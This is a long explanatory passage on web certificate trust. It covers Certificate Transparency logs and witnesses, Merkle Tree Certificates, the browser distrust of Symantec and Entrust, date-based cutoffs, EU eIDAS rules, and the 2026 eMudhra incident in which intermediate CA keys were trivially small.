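Two incidents at DigiCert, an American CA unrelated to DigiNotar, show what can go wrong with a log. In May 2020, attackers used a flaw in Salt, a server management program, to break into the machine that held one log's signing key. In 2021, a single bit flipped in a stored hash in another log, Yeti 2022, probably because of a hardware error, and the log signed a root computed from the wrong hash. DigiCert couldn't correct the hash without contradicting the signed root, and it couldn't find a certificate that matched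 the wrong hash, so it had to start a replacement log. The tree made the fault detectable, but nobody could tell from the hashes alone whether it was an accident or tampering.

Retiring a log does far less damage than removing a CA. Chrome still counts SCTs that a log issued before its retirement, as long as the certificate has another from a log in good standing, so most sites are unaffected. The same rule limits what a thief can do with a retired log's key. The thief can backdate an SCT but still needs another from a log in good standing, which will publish the certificate if its operator is honest.

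Changing a log's cryptography is harder. The 2013 specification allows a log to sign only with RSA or with elliptic-curve signatures on the P-256 curve. A log can't change its signature algorithm during its lifetime, even under version 2.0. To switch algorithms, its operator must freeze it, start a new log and resubmit any unexpired certificates that need fresh SCTs.

### How well the watching works

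CT has caught mistakes, including test certificates that Symantec issued for Google's domains without permission. Google, however, has the staff to watch every log and a direct interest in doing so. Most domain owners either rely on a monitoring service or don't watch the logs.

*Certificate Transparency in the Wild* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2019) tested five such services on 6,000 popular websites with about three million certificates in total. None of the services could guarantee a complete list of certificates for a domain, and for some domains even the five lists combined were probably incomplete. Ordinary owners could not realistically run their own monitors instead, because the logs they would need to follow were growing by about five million records a day. The services may have improved since then, but the study shows that an owner can search for a certificate that is in a public log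 and still not find it.

Detection time also depends on how often someone checks the log. Fotiou, Georgiadis and colleagues applied the idea to packaged software in *Improving the Security of Containerized Workloads using Transparency and Traceability Services* (2026), recording each signature in a public log called Rekor. They calculated that an entry can go undetected for as long as the interval between two checks. A domain owner who checks once a week could therefore miss a certificate for seven days, on top of the 48 hours that a log with a 24-hour merge delay may take to show it.

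Fotiou and colleagues suggest that users could wait for a set period after an entry appears before accepting the software. This would give monitors time to object, but it would also delay urgent security fixes. A similar wait would be awkward on the web, where a site may need a replacement certificate at once. They also assume that enough independent auditors exist, and leave open who those auditors would be.

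CT also reduces privacy, because its logs expose the names of servers that an organisation may never have advertised. An attacker can use a name such as vpn.bank.example to work out what software to look for.

### Witnesses

Witness cosigning is a more systematic defence against split views than gossip. A witness is an independent server that stores the last tree head it accepted from each log. When a log produces a new tree head, the witness requests a consistency proof between the two and signs the new one only if the proof is valid. It doesn't need to store the certificates, so it takes few resources to run. Clients accept a tree head only if enough witnesses have signed it.

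The protection depends on how many witness signatures clients require. Suppose there are five witnesses and every client requires signatures from four of them. Two conflicting histories would need eight signatures in total, so at least three witnesses would have to sign both, which an honest witness never does. If clients required only two signatures, the operator could show one history to two witnesses and a different one to two others, and no witness would have broken a rule.

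A witness checks only that the log adds new entries without changing or removing old ones. It will sign a tree head that covers a false certificate, so someone still has to read the entries. Chrome's current policy requires SCTs but not witness signatures, though the design that browser makers plan to adopt next includes them.

### Merkle Tree Certificates

The new design is needed because signatures that can resist quantum computers are much larger than today's. Benjamin, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) note in *Merkle Tree Certificates* that a present-day signature can take as little as 64 bytes, while one made with ML-DSA-44, a post-quantum scheme, takes 2,420. Two SCTs and the CA's signature on a certificate would therefore add 7,260 bytes to each new connection. Let's Encrypt (2026) expects that replacing all of today's certificate signatures with post-quantum ones would bring the opening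 exchange well above 10 kilobytes, slowing connections and causing some to fail.

Under CT, a CA signs a certificate and has it logged. With Merkle Tree Certificates, the CA issues a certificate by adding it to its own log.

1. The CA checks the applicant's control of the domain and adds an entry to its log.
2. It signs the new state of the log. This signature states that the CA issued every entry in the tree.
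3. It sends the new state to cosigners, which act as witnesses. Some of them are also mirrors, which keep and publish a full copy of the log.
4. The website receives a certificate that consists of its name and key, an inclusion proof, and signatures from the CA and the cosigners on the relevant part of the tree.

One set of signatures covers a whole batch of certificates. A smaller version of each certificate has no signatures. Browsers receive selected hashes from the CA's log, called landmarks, in the background, so the website sends only an inclusion proof that leads to one of them. If the landmark covers a million certificates, the proof takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. A website needs both versions because a browser that has missed its updates lacks the latest landmarks. *Get Ready for Seven-Day Certificates* (Ristić, 2026) reports that the version with signatures is available immediately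 and the smaller one typically a couple of hours later.

Ryan Hurst, a certificate specialist who writes the blog Unmitigated Risk, argues that this ends a decade-old compromise in CT, because it no longer relies on a promise to log certificates later. Google's *Cultivating a robust and efficient quantum-safe HTTPS* (2026) goes further and calls it impossible to issue a certificate without including it in a public tree. This is true for an honest CA but somewhat too strong in general, because an attacker who has the keys of the CA and of enough cosigners could build a private tree, and browsers would accept certificates from it. The new design removes the risk that a promise to log goes unfulfilled, but collusion remains possible, as it is today.

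The Merkle Tree design also lets a browser reject a range of log entries by number, without knowing what each one contains. This would have helped against the false DigiNotar certificates that investigators never recovered.

As of early December 2026, the design is still a draft at the IETF, and browsers and CAs are testing it. Google began a trial with the internet company Cloudflare in which an ordinary certificate backs up each certificate of the new kind. Google plans to start public use with existing log operators in the first quarter of 2027 and to admit other CAs from the third quarter. Its *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026), dated 3 December, confirms that Google is working with CAs to make the certificates available "very early next year" and reports that most other major browsers have announced support.

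Ivezic's *Apple MTC Policy Raises the Bar for Post-Quantum PKI* (2026) reports that Apple has also committed to the design, with rules that require three cosignatures and limit certificates to seven days. A short lifetime helps when revocation fails, because a false certificate soon expires. Cloudflare's *Building a post-quantum certificate authority with Merkle Tree Certificates* (2026) announces a new CA that will issue Merkle Tree Certificates at scale. Let's Encrypt has a contract worth more than €1 million from Germany's Sovereign Tech Agency to bring its own version from testing to production by the end of 2027. Google's *Chrome MTC Testing and Validation Trust Store* tells CAs to generate new cosigner keys for production rather than reuse their test keys.

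The old system will continue alongside the new one for years. Ristić expects that some sites will need up to four certificates at once to satisfy old and new browsers. As long as a browser accepts both kinds, an attacker who can forge the older kind may use that. Google plans to let sites opt out of the older certificates, but only in the phase that begins in the third quarter of 2027. Browser makers will still decide which CAs to trust, though Google wants applicants to prove themselves first by running mirrors.

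### Three conditions

CT can expose a false certificate only if the signed statements are public and countable, someone can recognise a false one, and clients refuse anything that isn't logged.

Certificates must be public so that domain owners can search them. Publication alone isn't enough, because an operator who could quietly remove or swap entries could hide a false certificate after using it. The signed tree head fixes the number of entries and their contents, so an investigator can examine all of them and know that none is missing.

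A public log helps expose false statements only if someone can tell that they are false. A false certificate for bank.example looks the same in the log as a genuine one, with a valid signature from a real CA. The bank can tell them apart because it knows which certificates it ordered. Google is exploring a way to make this easier for outsiders, in which CAs would publish lasting proof that each applicant controlled the domain, and anyone could check that proof.

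An attacker can avoid all of this by not logging the certificate, unless the victim's software requires evidence of logging. Laurie and colleagues intended from the start that browsers would eventually reject unlogged certificates, because this forces CAs to log everything. Each program has to check for itself. If an email program doesn't check for SCTs, an attacker can present it with a false certificate for a bank that the bank's monitor will not detect, even if the monitor works perfectly.

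## Symantec and Entrust: withdrawing trust from a large authority

Browser makers could drop DigiNotar within days because its customers were mostly Dutch. Symantec, an American security company, was much harder to remove. It ran several of the web's oldest CAs under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, and Google put its share at more than 30% of all valid certificates in January 2015. Over the next two years it emerged that Symantec had issued certificates for domains whose owners had never asked for them, and had barely supervised partner companies that could issue them in its name. Chrome did not fully stop trusting Symantec's old certificates until October 2018. In 2024 browser makers withdrew trust from Entrust, another long-established CA, within months and with much less disruption. Nobody reported a stolen signing key in either case.

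### Test certificates for other people's domains

On 14 September 2015, Symantec's Thawte brand signed an Extended Validation (EV) precertificate for google.com and www.google.com that Google had not requested. For an EV certificate, a CA also checks the legal identity of the site's owner. Chrome had required CT logging for EV certificates since January, and *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015) reported on 18 September that Google's staff had found the precertificate in the logs.

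Symantec disclosed 23 test certificates it had issued without the knowledge of the domains' owners, which included Google and the browser maker Opera. Google's staff then found several more in the logs with "a few minutes of work", according to *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015). After a second audit, Symantec disclosed another 164 certificates for 76 domains and 2,458 for domains that nobody had registered. The unregistered domains had no visitors to deceive, and industry rules had allowed certificates for them until April 2014. The certificates for registered domains were more serious because Symantec's staff had access to the private keys.

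In its incident report, Symantec blamed "specific individuals" for breaking company policy, and it dismissed three employees. A later version of the report described wider problems. Testers could use old tools to request certificates that nobody reviewed, and staff who checked applications sometimes skipped steps when the request came from a colleague. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues*, which lists Symantec's failings and the company's replies, dates these problems from April 2009 to September 2015, a period long enough that they are hard to attribute to three employees.

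Sleevi was particularly concerned that Symantec could not establish the extent of the problem even after a warning and an audit. Symantec undercounted despite controlling its records, unlike DigiNotar, which had lost control of its own to an intruder. Google responded by requiring Symantec to log every certificate it issued from 1 June 2016, so that outsiders could count them.

### Partners who could issue in Symantec's name

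In January 2017 a post on Mozilla's public security list drew attention to more questionable certificates. They came from CrossCert, a Korean company and one of four partners that could issue certificates from Symantec's intermediates. The certificates didn't show which partner had issued them, so a browser could not reject CrossCert's and keep the rest.

CrossCert's employees had overridden warnings in Symantec's issuing system, and Symantec had no procedure for reviewing the overrides. Symantec relied mainly on annual audits to check its partners, but the audits were poor. CrossCert had narrowed the scope of its audit to save money, and Symantec did not notice until 2017. An audit of another partner, Certsuperior, described badly trained staff, an insecure network and people who should not have had access to issue certificates.

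Google wrote that the misissuance had grown from 127 certificates to at least 30,000. According to Mozilla's list, investigators confirmed only the 127, some of which had just a misspelt name or the word "test" in a company field. The 30,000 figure combines more than 10,000 certificates from CrossCert with more than 20,000 from the other partners, which Symantec had agreed to review. Nobody showed that most of these were false, but they couldn't be verified either, because the review of the other partners' certificates relied on the partners' own logs.

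Symantec closed the partner programme quickly, and Mozilla gave it credit for that. Symantec had been slower to act against UniCredit, an Italian bank that ran its own intermediate under one of Symantec's roots. UniCredit went without a proper audit and repeatedly broke the rules on certificate contents. Symantec told it to stop issuing certificates but revoked the intermediate only after UniCredit issued another one in October 2016.

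### Nineteen months from proposal to removal

Google's first proposal, published in March 2017, would limit new Symantec certificates to a validity of nine months. Chrome would reject existing ones in stages, beginning with those valid for more than 33 months and lowering the limit to nine months over six versions. Chrome would also stop showing the verified company name on Symantec's EV certificates for at least a year.

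Google decided against withdrawing trust in Symantec immediately because sites would have had to find a new CA in a hurry. Some sites also needed Symantec's old roots, since older devices recognised few others. Users would meanwhile have seen so many warnings that they might have learned to ignore them. Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the certificate checks in Firefox, although Google said this overstated the likely impact because busy sites dominated the figure.

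Some people objected that the proposal was too harsh, and others that it was too lenient. One site owner accused Google of hurting innocent customers to punish their supplier. Another participant asked whether Symantec was "too big to fail", since Chrome had been harsher with the last CA it dropped. The comparison had some basis, because when Chrome withdrew trust from two smaller CAs, WoSign and StartCom, Google (2016) warned that some of their customers' existing certificates might stop working in the next stage. Another suggestion was that Chrome show milder warnings first, but Sleevi replied that browsers would then keep sending login cookies over connections that might not be safe.

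By May, Symantec, Google and Mozilla were negotiating, as Gerv (2017) described it on Mozilla's list. In July, Gerv (2017) wrote that Mozilla could accept Google's dates or act sooner and make Firefox the first browser to break sites. Mozilla accepted the dates. According to Qualys' *Google and Mozilla are Deprecating Existing Symantec Certificates* (2017), the first proposal had looked likely to paralyse Symantec. The final plan let Symantec stay in business if another CA ran its issuing systems.

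Symantec chose DigiCert for this and then decided to sell it the whole certificate business. Google's *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017) set the timetable:

- From 1 December 2017, new certificates had to come from DigiCert's systems.
- From about 17 April 2018, Chrome 66 would reject certificates that Symantec had issued before 1 June 2016, the date on which its duty to log everything began.
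- From about 23 October 2018, Chrome 70 would reject everything from the old systems.

Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* says that Chrome rolled out even the last step gradually and made it the default only in Chrome 71. For 21 months after the discovery of the CrossCert certificates, Chrome's users therefore kept relying on at least some certificates from systems in which Google had publicly lost confidence.

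### Entrust: late revocations and broken promises

Entrust's trouble began in March 2024 with about 26,668 EV certificates that lacked a required link to the document describing its issuing practices. The omission did not help anyone impersonate a site, but industry rules required Entrust to revoke the certificates within five days. Entrust initially chose to keep issuing certificates without the link and proposed changing the rule that required it. By 1 May it had revoked only 55% of the affected certificates, according to Mozilla's *CA/Entrust Issues* (2024). Of another 1,176 faulty certificates, it had revoked 26%.

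In a letter to its community, Mozilla (2024) called the original faults relatively minor but said that Entrust's response had made them much worse. Entrust had made seven promises after similar incidents in 2020, including that it would not decide against revoking certificates and would encourage customers to automate replacing them. Participants on Mozilla's mailing list complained that Entrust charged extra for automation. One noted that Entrust claimed it could carry out a mass revocation on time, but attributed one of its delays to how few people had the authority to start one.

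The five-day deadline is useful even for a fault as minor as a missing web address, because a CA that needs months to replace harmless certificates will probably struggle to replace dangerous ones. It is safer to discover this through a harmless fault than in an emergency, which is when DigiNotar's customers learned how long replacement takes.

Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced on 27 June that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates, citing six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. Wilkinson (2024) replied for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement* that the company had misread the rules and allowed customers extensions that the rules did not permit. Wilkinson called the later errors unrelated to security and listed reforms, including a new board to review changes. Mozilla followed Google on 31 July. Wilson (2024)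 found in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS* that Entrust's new promises were "not meaningfully different" from those it had broken.

Some observers thought that root programs should try milder sanctions first. *Beyond Distrust, what can a root program do?* notes that Let's Encrypt also once failed to revoke certificates on time, which led to a useful new way for CAs to tell websites' software to renew early. The argument is weaker in Entrust's case because Entrust had already had four years to keep its promises.

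Entrust arranged to sell certificates issued by another CA, SSL.com, and to vet the applicants itself. In January 2025 it announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025). Sectigo later reported having moved more than half a million certificates to its own platform, which it called the largest such migration in the industry's history (Sectigo, 2025).

### How distrust by date works

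Chrome continued to accept Entrust certificates with at least one SCT, the signed timestamp from a public log, dated on or before 11 November 2024. It showed a full-page warning for sites whose certificates had only later SCTs. Existing customers could keep using their certificates until they expired, up to 398 days after issue, so most would move to a new CA at their next renewal, when they had to replace the certificate anyway.

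The date has to come from the log because a CA can write any start date into its own certificates. In 2016, after browsers had begun to reject new certificates that used SHA-1, an outdated hash function, the Chinese CA WoSign backdated some of its new SHA-1 certificates to December 2015. Mozilla exposed the backdating by identifying three whose embedded SCTs were from 2016. When Mozilla (2016) later imposed a cutoff on WoSign and StartCom, Firefox still had to rely on the dates in the certificates, and Mozilla threatened immediate and permanent removal if it discovered any more backdating.

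A dishonest log operator, or someone who has stolen a log's key, can also backdate an SCT. Chrome's rule uses the earliest SCT, so one backdated SCT is enough to make a new certificate appear to predate the cutoff. *How to distrust a CA without any certificate errors* (2025) acknowledges this risk but notes that there is no evidence of it ever happening. It suggests that browsers could require every SCT to predate the cutoff, so that an attacker would need backdated SCTs from several logs.

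The cutoff can also be in the past. If a thief took a CA's key in March and the CA found out in May, browsers could accept certificates logged before March and reject the rest. This would have helped a great deal with DigiNotar. The intruder might have copied the serial numbers and dates of older certificates, but an SCT also covers the public key, so a forged copy could not have reused the original's SCT. The Dutch government could then have kept most of its old certificates while browsers rejected the false ones. The method works only if investigators know when the intruder first gained access, because a cutoff that is too late lets false certificates through.

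Software outside the browsers handles cutoffs badly. Many Linux programs use Mozilla's list of roots in a format that has no standard place for a cutoff date. In *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended*, Ayer (2024) surveyed the packages that distribute this list. Most ignored the date, so programs using them would keep accepting new Entrust certificates. Others removed the root entirely, which would break old certificates that were supposed to keep working. Ayer also thought Firefox's cutoff offered almost no security, because Firefox did not yet require CT and a CA could backdate certificates. Firefox has since begun to require CT. Ayer proposed instead rejecting any Entrust certificate that expires after 2 January 2026, 398 days after Mozilla's cutoff. A CA would gain little by backdating under this rule, because the certificate would still have to expire by that date.

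Google has continued to use cutoffs. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Google, 2025) announced one for Chunghwa Telecom of Taiwan and Netlock of Hungary, again for a pattern of failures. In 2026 Google announced another for a root belonging to the Spanish CA Firmaprofesional, whose intermediates did not meet a new rule that Chrome's roots must serve only websites (Firmaprofesional, 2026). That year it also acted against eMudhra, an Indian CA with a much more serious fault, signing keys that anyone could compute.

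### Who gave the browser makers this power?

The root programs have a fairly good record of acting in the open. Google put its Symantec plan up for public comment and changed it substantially. Mozilla published Symantec's replies next to the charges and struck out two charges for which it found insufficient evidence. Entrust had to submit a written defence by a deadline, and anyone could read and criticise it. The programs have removed large companies as well as small ones, so CAs have reason to take the programs' rules seriously.

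Even so, a few unelected companies make these decisions. Google has the final say over Chrome's list, with no independent appeal. In 2017 it complained that neither Microsoft nor Apple announced changes in trust beforehand, so Google's and Mozilla's openness is voluntary. One participant in the Entrust debate argued that a CA's first duty is to web users rather than to the CA's customers. Another doubted that a CA's shareholders would accept this, or that the law of its home country would support it.

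Google also has a conflict of interest because it runs its own CA. In a thread opened by sahsanu, in *[OffTopic] Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, one commenter wondered, half in jest, whether this explained Google's severity towards Symantec, and another answered that Symantec's failure to follow the rules was the more likely reason. The second explanation is better supported, since Mozilla reached similar conclusions from published evidence. A less speculative problem is that Google and Apple ran intermediates under a Symantec root, and the final plan exempted independently operated and audited intermediates that Symantec had already disclosed. The exemption made technical sense because Symantec did not operate those CAs, but Google benefited from a rule it had helped to write.

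Article 45 of the revised eIDAS regulation, the European Union's law on electronic identity, gave governments a formal role. It requires browsers to recognise "qualified" certificates, which come from government-supervised issuers, and to display the owner's verified identity. Supporters wanted visitors to know which company was behind a site, and did not want American firms to make the final decision about European issuers. In November 2023 hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft. They warned that a member state could approve an issuer, use its keys to intercept traffic anywhere in the EU, and prevent browsers from removing it.

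Legislators kept Article 45 when they adopted the regulation in 2024, but added safeguards. A recital leaves browser makers free to choose how they secure and encrypt connections. This appears to let a browser take the site owner's identity from a qualified certificate while encrypting with a different certificate from its own list of roots. Article 45a allows a browser maker to act against particular certificates if it has substantiated concerns about a security breach or a loss of integrity. The browser maker must report this to the authorities. If the supervisor investigates and does not withdraw the certificate's qualified status, it asks the browser maker to end the measures.

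These safeguards would probably cover another DigiNotar, where clear evidence showed an intruder. An issuer like Entrust would be harder to handle under Article 45a, because late revocations and broken promises do not show that any particular certificate is unsafe. Root programs have often acted on this kind of evidence before anyone was harmed, and some of that protection is lost if they must wait for a breach. In return, European issuers get a decision from a public authority accountable to someone other than a competitor.

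### When there is no other signer

A threat to withdraw trust is credible only if the people who depend on the signer can switch to another without unacceptable expense or disruption. Google could eventually remove Symantec because any site could replace its certificate with one from another CA. DigiCert took over Symantec's certificate issuance, so customers could also stay with the same brand. Entrust's customers had many alternatives and a full renewal cycle to choose one. The Dutch government, by contrast, had no replacement ready for DigiNotar.

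This condition is harder to meet with chips. A law firm that runs a model on Intel processors needs Intel to confirm that they are genuine, because AMD cannot. If the firm loses confidence in Intel's keys or procedures, it has to move to different hardware, which may take months and require changes to its software. A cloud company with thousands of such machines would be under strong pressure to keep using them. Transferring the signing to another company, which worked for Symantec, would also be difficult. The new signer would have to know which keys belong to genuine chips, and for chips already in use, the manufacturer's records might be its only source.

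Distrust by date would not help much with quotes either. A website certificate is signed once and used for months, so browsers can keep accepting old certificates after they stop trusting new ones from the same issuer. A chip signs each quote in response to a fresh nonce, so every quote is new. A cutoff could instead apply to the certificates that manufacturers issue for their chips' attestation keys. Customers could then keep trusting older chips, but only if an independent log had recorded when each certificate was issued.

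AI laboratories are in a slightly better position. Only the laboratory can say which files it released, but a hospital that has already verified a model can store the file hashes and keep using the model after it stops trusting the laboratory's key. The hospital would still need another way to authenticate updates, such as a second signature from an outside organisation that receives the files directly from the laboratory. For chips, the nearest equivalent is to buy from two manufacturers and keep the software working on both. Either arrangement will look like a waste of money in years when nothing goes wrong, but it has to be in place before the signer fails.

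## eMudhra, 2026: signing keys that anyone could compute

eMudhra is an Indian CA whose roots the main browsers accepted. In October 2026 a researcher reported that eight of its intermediates had private keys so small that anyone could work them out from the public certificates. One of the keys was the number 4. An attacker who noticed this could have issued a certificate for any website without breaking into anything. Browser makers blocked the intermediates within days, but a lot of other software has no way of receiving such a block. Hanno (2026), in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key*, writes that the web had never before seen a full compromise of private keys that could issue trusted certificates.

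### From the public key back to the private key

The eight keys belong to a signature scheme based on an elliptic curve called P-384. The private key is a whole number, *d*. The standard for the curve fixes a starting point, *G*, and a rule for adding points. The public key is the point *d* × *G*, which is *G* added to itself *d* times. Computing it is quick even when *d* is huge. If *d* is a random 384-bit number, it has roughly 4 × 10¹¹⁵ possible values, and nobody knows a practical way to work it out from the public key.

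A toy curve shows what goes wrong when *d* is small. Its points have whole-number coordinates from 0 to 16 for which *y*² and *x*³ + 2*x* + 2 leave the same remainder when divided by 17. If *G* is (5, 1), the addition rule gives (6, 3) for 2 × *G*, (10, 6) for 3 × *G* and (3, 1) for 4 × *G*. Someone who sees the public key (3, 1) can try 1, 2, 3 and so on as the private key, and finds it on the fourth try. The coordinates on P-384 are enormous, but the search works the same way.

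In *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, Helme (2026) recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second. Six of them (4, 56, 115, 155, 156 and 230) belonged to intermediates for websites. The other two (66 and 237) belonged to intermediates for code signing, which shows who published a program. Every key fits into eight bits, so the search takes at most 255 steps. A proper key has 376 more bits, each of which doubles the number of possibilities.

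The certificates looked normal because the point 4 × *G* is a valid public key and, as Helme notes, passes every structural check. The researcher who reported the problem, known only as Wayne, proved it by signing a short message with each of the eight private keys. *How Does a Private Key End Up Being 4?* (shenetworks, 2026) reports that Wayne found the problem while "playing with some new toys".

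### The ceremony of 30 April 2025

A key ceremony is the scripted, witnessed procedure in which a CA creates its keys. At this one, eMudhra was creating keys that it planned to export to data centres in the United States and Europe, for customers whose data had to stay in their region, so it added a rehearsal of the export. To move a key between HSMs, one device encrypts ("wraps") it and the other decrypts ("unwraps") it.

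Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes the explanations that eMudhra gave on Mozilla's public bug tracker. They suggest this sequence:

1. The script generated a sound key for each CA inside the HSM.
2. It wrapped each key, unwrapped it and imported it again. This should have produced an identical copy.
3. Because of a flaw in the script, the HSM instead ended up with a second, much weaker key under the same label as the first.
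4. eMudhra used the weak keys by mistake to create its certificate signing requests, the files that hold a public key for a CA to sign. Its root then signed them.
5. It sent the same requests to Sectigo, another large CA, which also signed them.

These explanations don't show how a key could shrink to a single byte. Schneier (2026), in *Compromised TLS Certificates*, quotes two guesses from an Ars Technica article. One is that somebody set a "size" parameter to 1, and the other is that example code ended up in the production system. Hochstein notes that customers had asked for regional storage as a security measure, and that the fault came in through a test.

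The rehearsal could have caught the fault. A re-imported key is correct only if its public key matches the original's, and comparing the two would have taken a moment. That check would have worked whatever the flaw in the script was.

Importing keys is a known weak point. Entrust's HSM manual *Working with keys* recommends generating a new key whenever possible instead of importing one. Chip makers that copy attestation keys into their chips are importing a key into every device.

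### Why nobody noticed for 535 days

Wayne reported the keys on 17 October 2026, 535 days after the ceremony. By comparison, DigiNotar's false Google certificate lasted 50 days. eMudhra had several of the safeguards expected of a careful CA, but they protected against other dangers.

eMudhra advertises that its HSM-based products never expose private keys in software and that sensitive operations need several independent approvals. These are sensible precautions against theft. They do nothing for a key that an outsider can guess, and an HSM can store the number 4 as securely as any other number.

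The people at the ceremony could confirm that everyone followed the script, but the script itself was wrong, and they could not inspect the private keys inside the HSM. eMudhra later told Google that the participants had created two objects with the same label for each CA, and that the company had not understood that the two objects held different data.

Two independent audits also missed the problem, according to *Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026). This may be partly because an auditor can carry out such an audit thoroughly without doing any arithmetic on a public key. For example, BDO's earlier *Independent Assurance Report*, from 2018, assessed a statement by eMudhra's management about how the company ran its CAs and disclosed its practices.

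Sectigo had the best opportunity to catch the weak keys, because it received the public keys from outside and had no stake in the ceremony. A signing request normally carries a signature made with the applicant's private key, to prove that the applicant has it. A signature made with a private key of 4 is still valid, so the requests would have passed that test. Sectigo signed all eight keys in May 2025 under an old root called AAA Certificate Services. This cross-signing meant that software that trusted Sectigo's root but had never accepted eMudhra's would now accept the weak keys too.

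Another possible clue came on 6 June 2025, 37 days after the ceremony, when eMudhra had to replace six lists of revoked certificates because it had signed them with the wrong private key. It told Mozilla about this in a separate bug report. Two different keys under one label could cause this kind of mix-up, and the number of weak website intermediates was also six. The connection is only an inference, but an investigator who had asked why a wrong key was available might have found the weak keys 16 months earlier.

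### A check that anyone could have run

A simple test would have caught all eight keys by comparing every new public key with a precomputed list of the first 255 multiples of *G*. The test requires no access to the CA.

In November 2025, contributor Theo Buehler proposed almost exactly this for badkeys, a program Hanno maintains that looks for weak public keys. Buehler suggested that it check for elliptic-curve keys with small private values. Hanno liked the idea and wrote a script that generated the keys for values up to 16 on the most common curves, including the key for 4. Hanno was also regularly scanning a public database that contains every current root and intermediate certificate. Adding the new keys to the program's blocklist would have exposed one of eMudhra's CAs at the next scan, and investigators would surely then have tested the others.

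Hanno instead looked for a more elegant method covering a much larger range. An expert suggested Pollard's kangaroo algorithm, which takes roughly twice as many steps as the square root of the number of candidates. Searching all keys below 2⁶⁴ would take about 2³³ steps, or nine billion, which an ordinary computer can manage. But the algorithm was awkward to implement, and other work took priority. A different tool eventually found the keys. Many people have since searched for small elliptic-curve keys elsewhere, and as of 3 December Hanno knew of no others in production.

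The industry already had rules about weak keys, but they were aimed at customers' keys. A draft from the CA/Browser Forum (2022), where CAs and browser makers agree on common rules, told CAs to reject keys with either of two known flaws. Another draft, posted by Chris K (2022), covered revoking a customer's certificate once someone shows an easy way to compute its private key.

One of the two flaws came from a faulty version of OpenSSL, an encryption library, in Debian Linux. For a given type of machine and length of key, it could produce only 32,768 different keys (15 bits of uncertainty), one for each possible process number.

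The other flaw, ROCA, is closer to eMudhra's case because it was in security hardware. In 2017 a team led by researchers at Masaryk University in the Czech Republic showed that a software library in chips made by Infineon generated RSA keys with a hidden pattern. To save time, the library built its secret primes from powers of 65,537, which left traces in the public key. The chips were in identity cards and in the security modules of many computers, and had passed formal security certification.

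Anyone could check for those traces by division. The public number *n* of an affected key always leaves a remainder of 1 or 10 when divided by 11, whereas an ordinary *n* can leave any remainder from 1 to 10. When divided by 37, an affected *n* always leaves 1, 10 or 26, out of 36 possible remainders. About one in 60 ordinary keys passes both tests, and testing a few more divisors makes a false match very unlikely.

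Breaking a ROCA key of the usual length still took a lot of computing time, whereas breaking eMudhra's keys took almost none. But ROCA affected millions of devices, and owners had to replace keys or chips to fix it. Certification failed in both cases for a similar reason, because it covered the process and the device more closely than the keys they produced. Testing the public keys is easy enough that anyone who relies on a chip maker's or an AI laboratory's certificates could do it too. These tests find only the flaws that somebody has thought to look for, so a full-length key from a predictable random number generator would look normal until somebody discovered how the generator worked.

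### Blocking the keys

The report reached Google at 18:05 UTC on a Saturday. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a website set up to explain the incident, and Helme's account give these dates:

| October 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| 17 | Google and Mozilla blocked the intermediates in Chrome and Firefox. |
| 19 | Apple blocked them on its devices. Makers of other software received a private warning. Certifi, a list of roots that many Python programs use, dated its corrected version to this day. |
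| 20 | Microsoft blocked them on its platforms. Mozilla announced the compromise and released a root list without the eMudhra root above the weak keys. The corrected lists for curl, a download tool, and Alpine Linux carry this date. |

Ubuntu, Debian, Fedora and other Linux distributions also released fixes, as did the makers of the programming languages Go and Rust and of Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. FreeBSD's fix was still pending when the website compiled its list.

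eMudhra itself revoked the certificates within 14 hours, according to its chairman, V. Srinivasan. For most software this made no difference. Helme writes that curl, Python, Java, the version-control program git and most other programs outside browsers don't check for revocation by default. They also ignore CT, and they trust whatever roots are in a file on the disk.

Software that does check for revocation is often little safer. If a program refuses to connect whenever a CA's OCSP server doesn't answer, a fault at the CA cuts off every site that uses its certificates. Most browsers that made these queries therefore carried on without an answer, a policy called soft-fail. This keeps sites reachable when the server is down, but an attacker who can redirect a victim to a false website can usually block the query too, and the browser then accepts the revoked certificate.

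Browser makers get around this by sending out revocations in advance. Chrome regularly downloads a short list called CRLSet. Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) explains that the eMudhra entries took effect without a browser update or restart, and that they identified public keys and so blocked every certificate with those keys. Removing eMudhra's root instead would have left Sectigo's certificates for the same keys working, a problem Mozilla had already met with DigiNotar.

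Firefox has a similar list for intermediates, OneCRL. In 2015 Mozilla used it to block an intermediate that a CA's customer had loaded into a firewall to intercept traffic. For ordinary website certificates Firefox uses CRLite, which compresses the revocation status of the whole web into a file small enough to download. In its original design, a first filter recognises every revoked certificate but also flags some valid ones by mistake. Because CT lists the certificates that exist, Mozilla can test all of them, put the mistakes into a second filter, and repeat this until none are left. The browser can then check a certificate without contacting anyone. CRLite could not have listed forged eMudhra certificates because nobody knew whether there were any, so only blocking the intermediates could stop them.

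These lists reach only browsers, and everything else needs an update that somebody has to install. Brian Fox of the software security company Sonatype told Greig that trust stores are built into dozens of products and that most organisations have no record of where they are. Fox expects the problem to last longest in old releases, forgotten containers (packaged copies of a program with everything it needs to run) and devices whose makers supply their own lists.

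Some of this software, such as the installers Helme describes, downloads a script and runs it without checking a signature. An attacker who uses a forged certificate to intercept the download can run any program on the machine, often with full administrator rights. Automated build systems are also attractive targets because they fetch code from the internet while holding passwords and signing keys.

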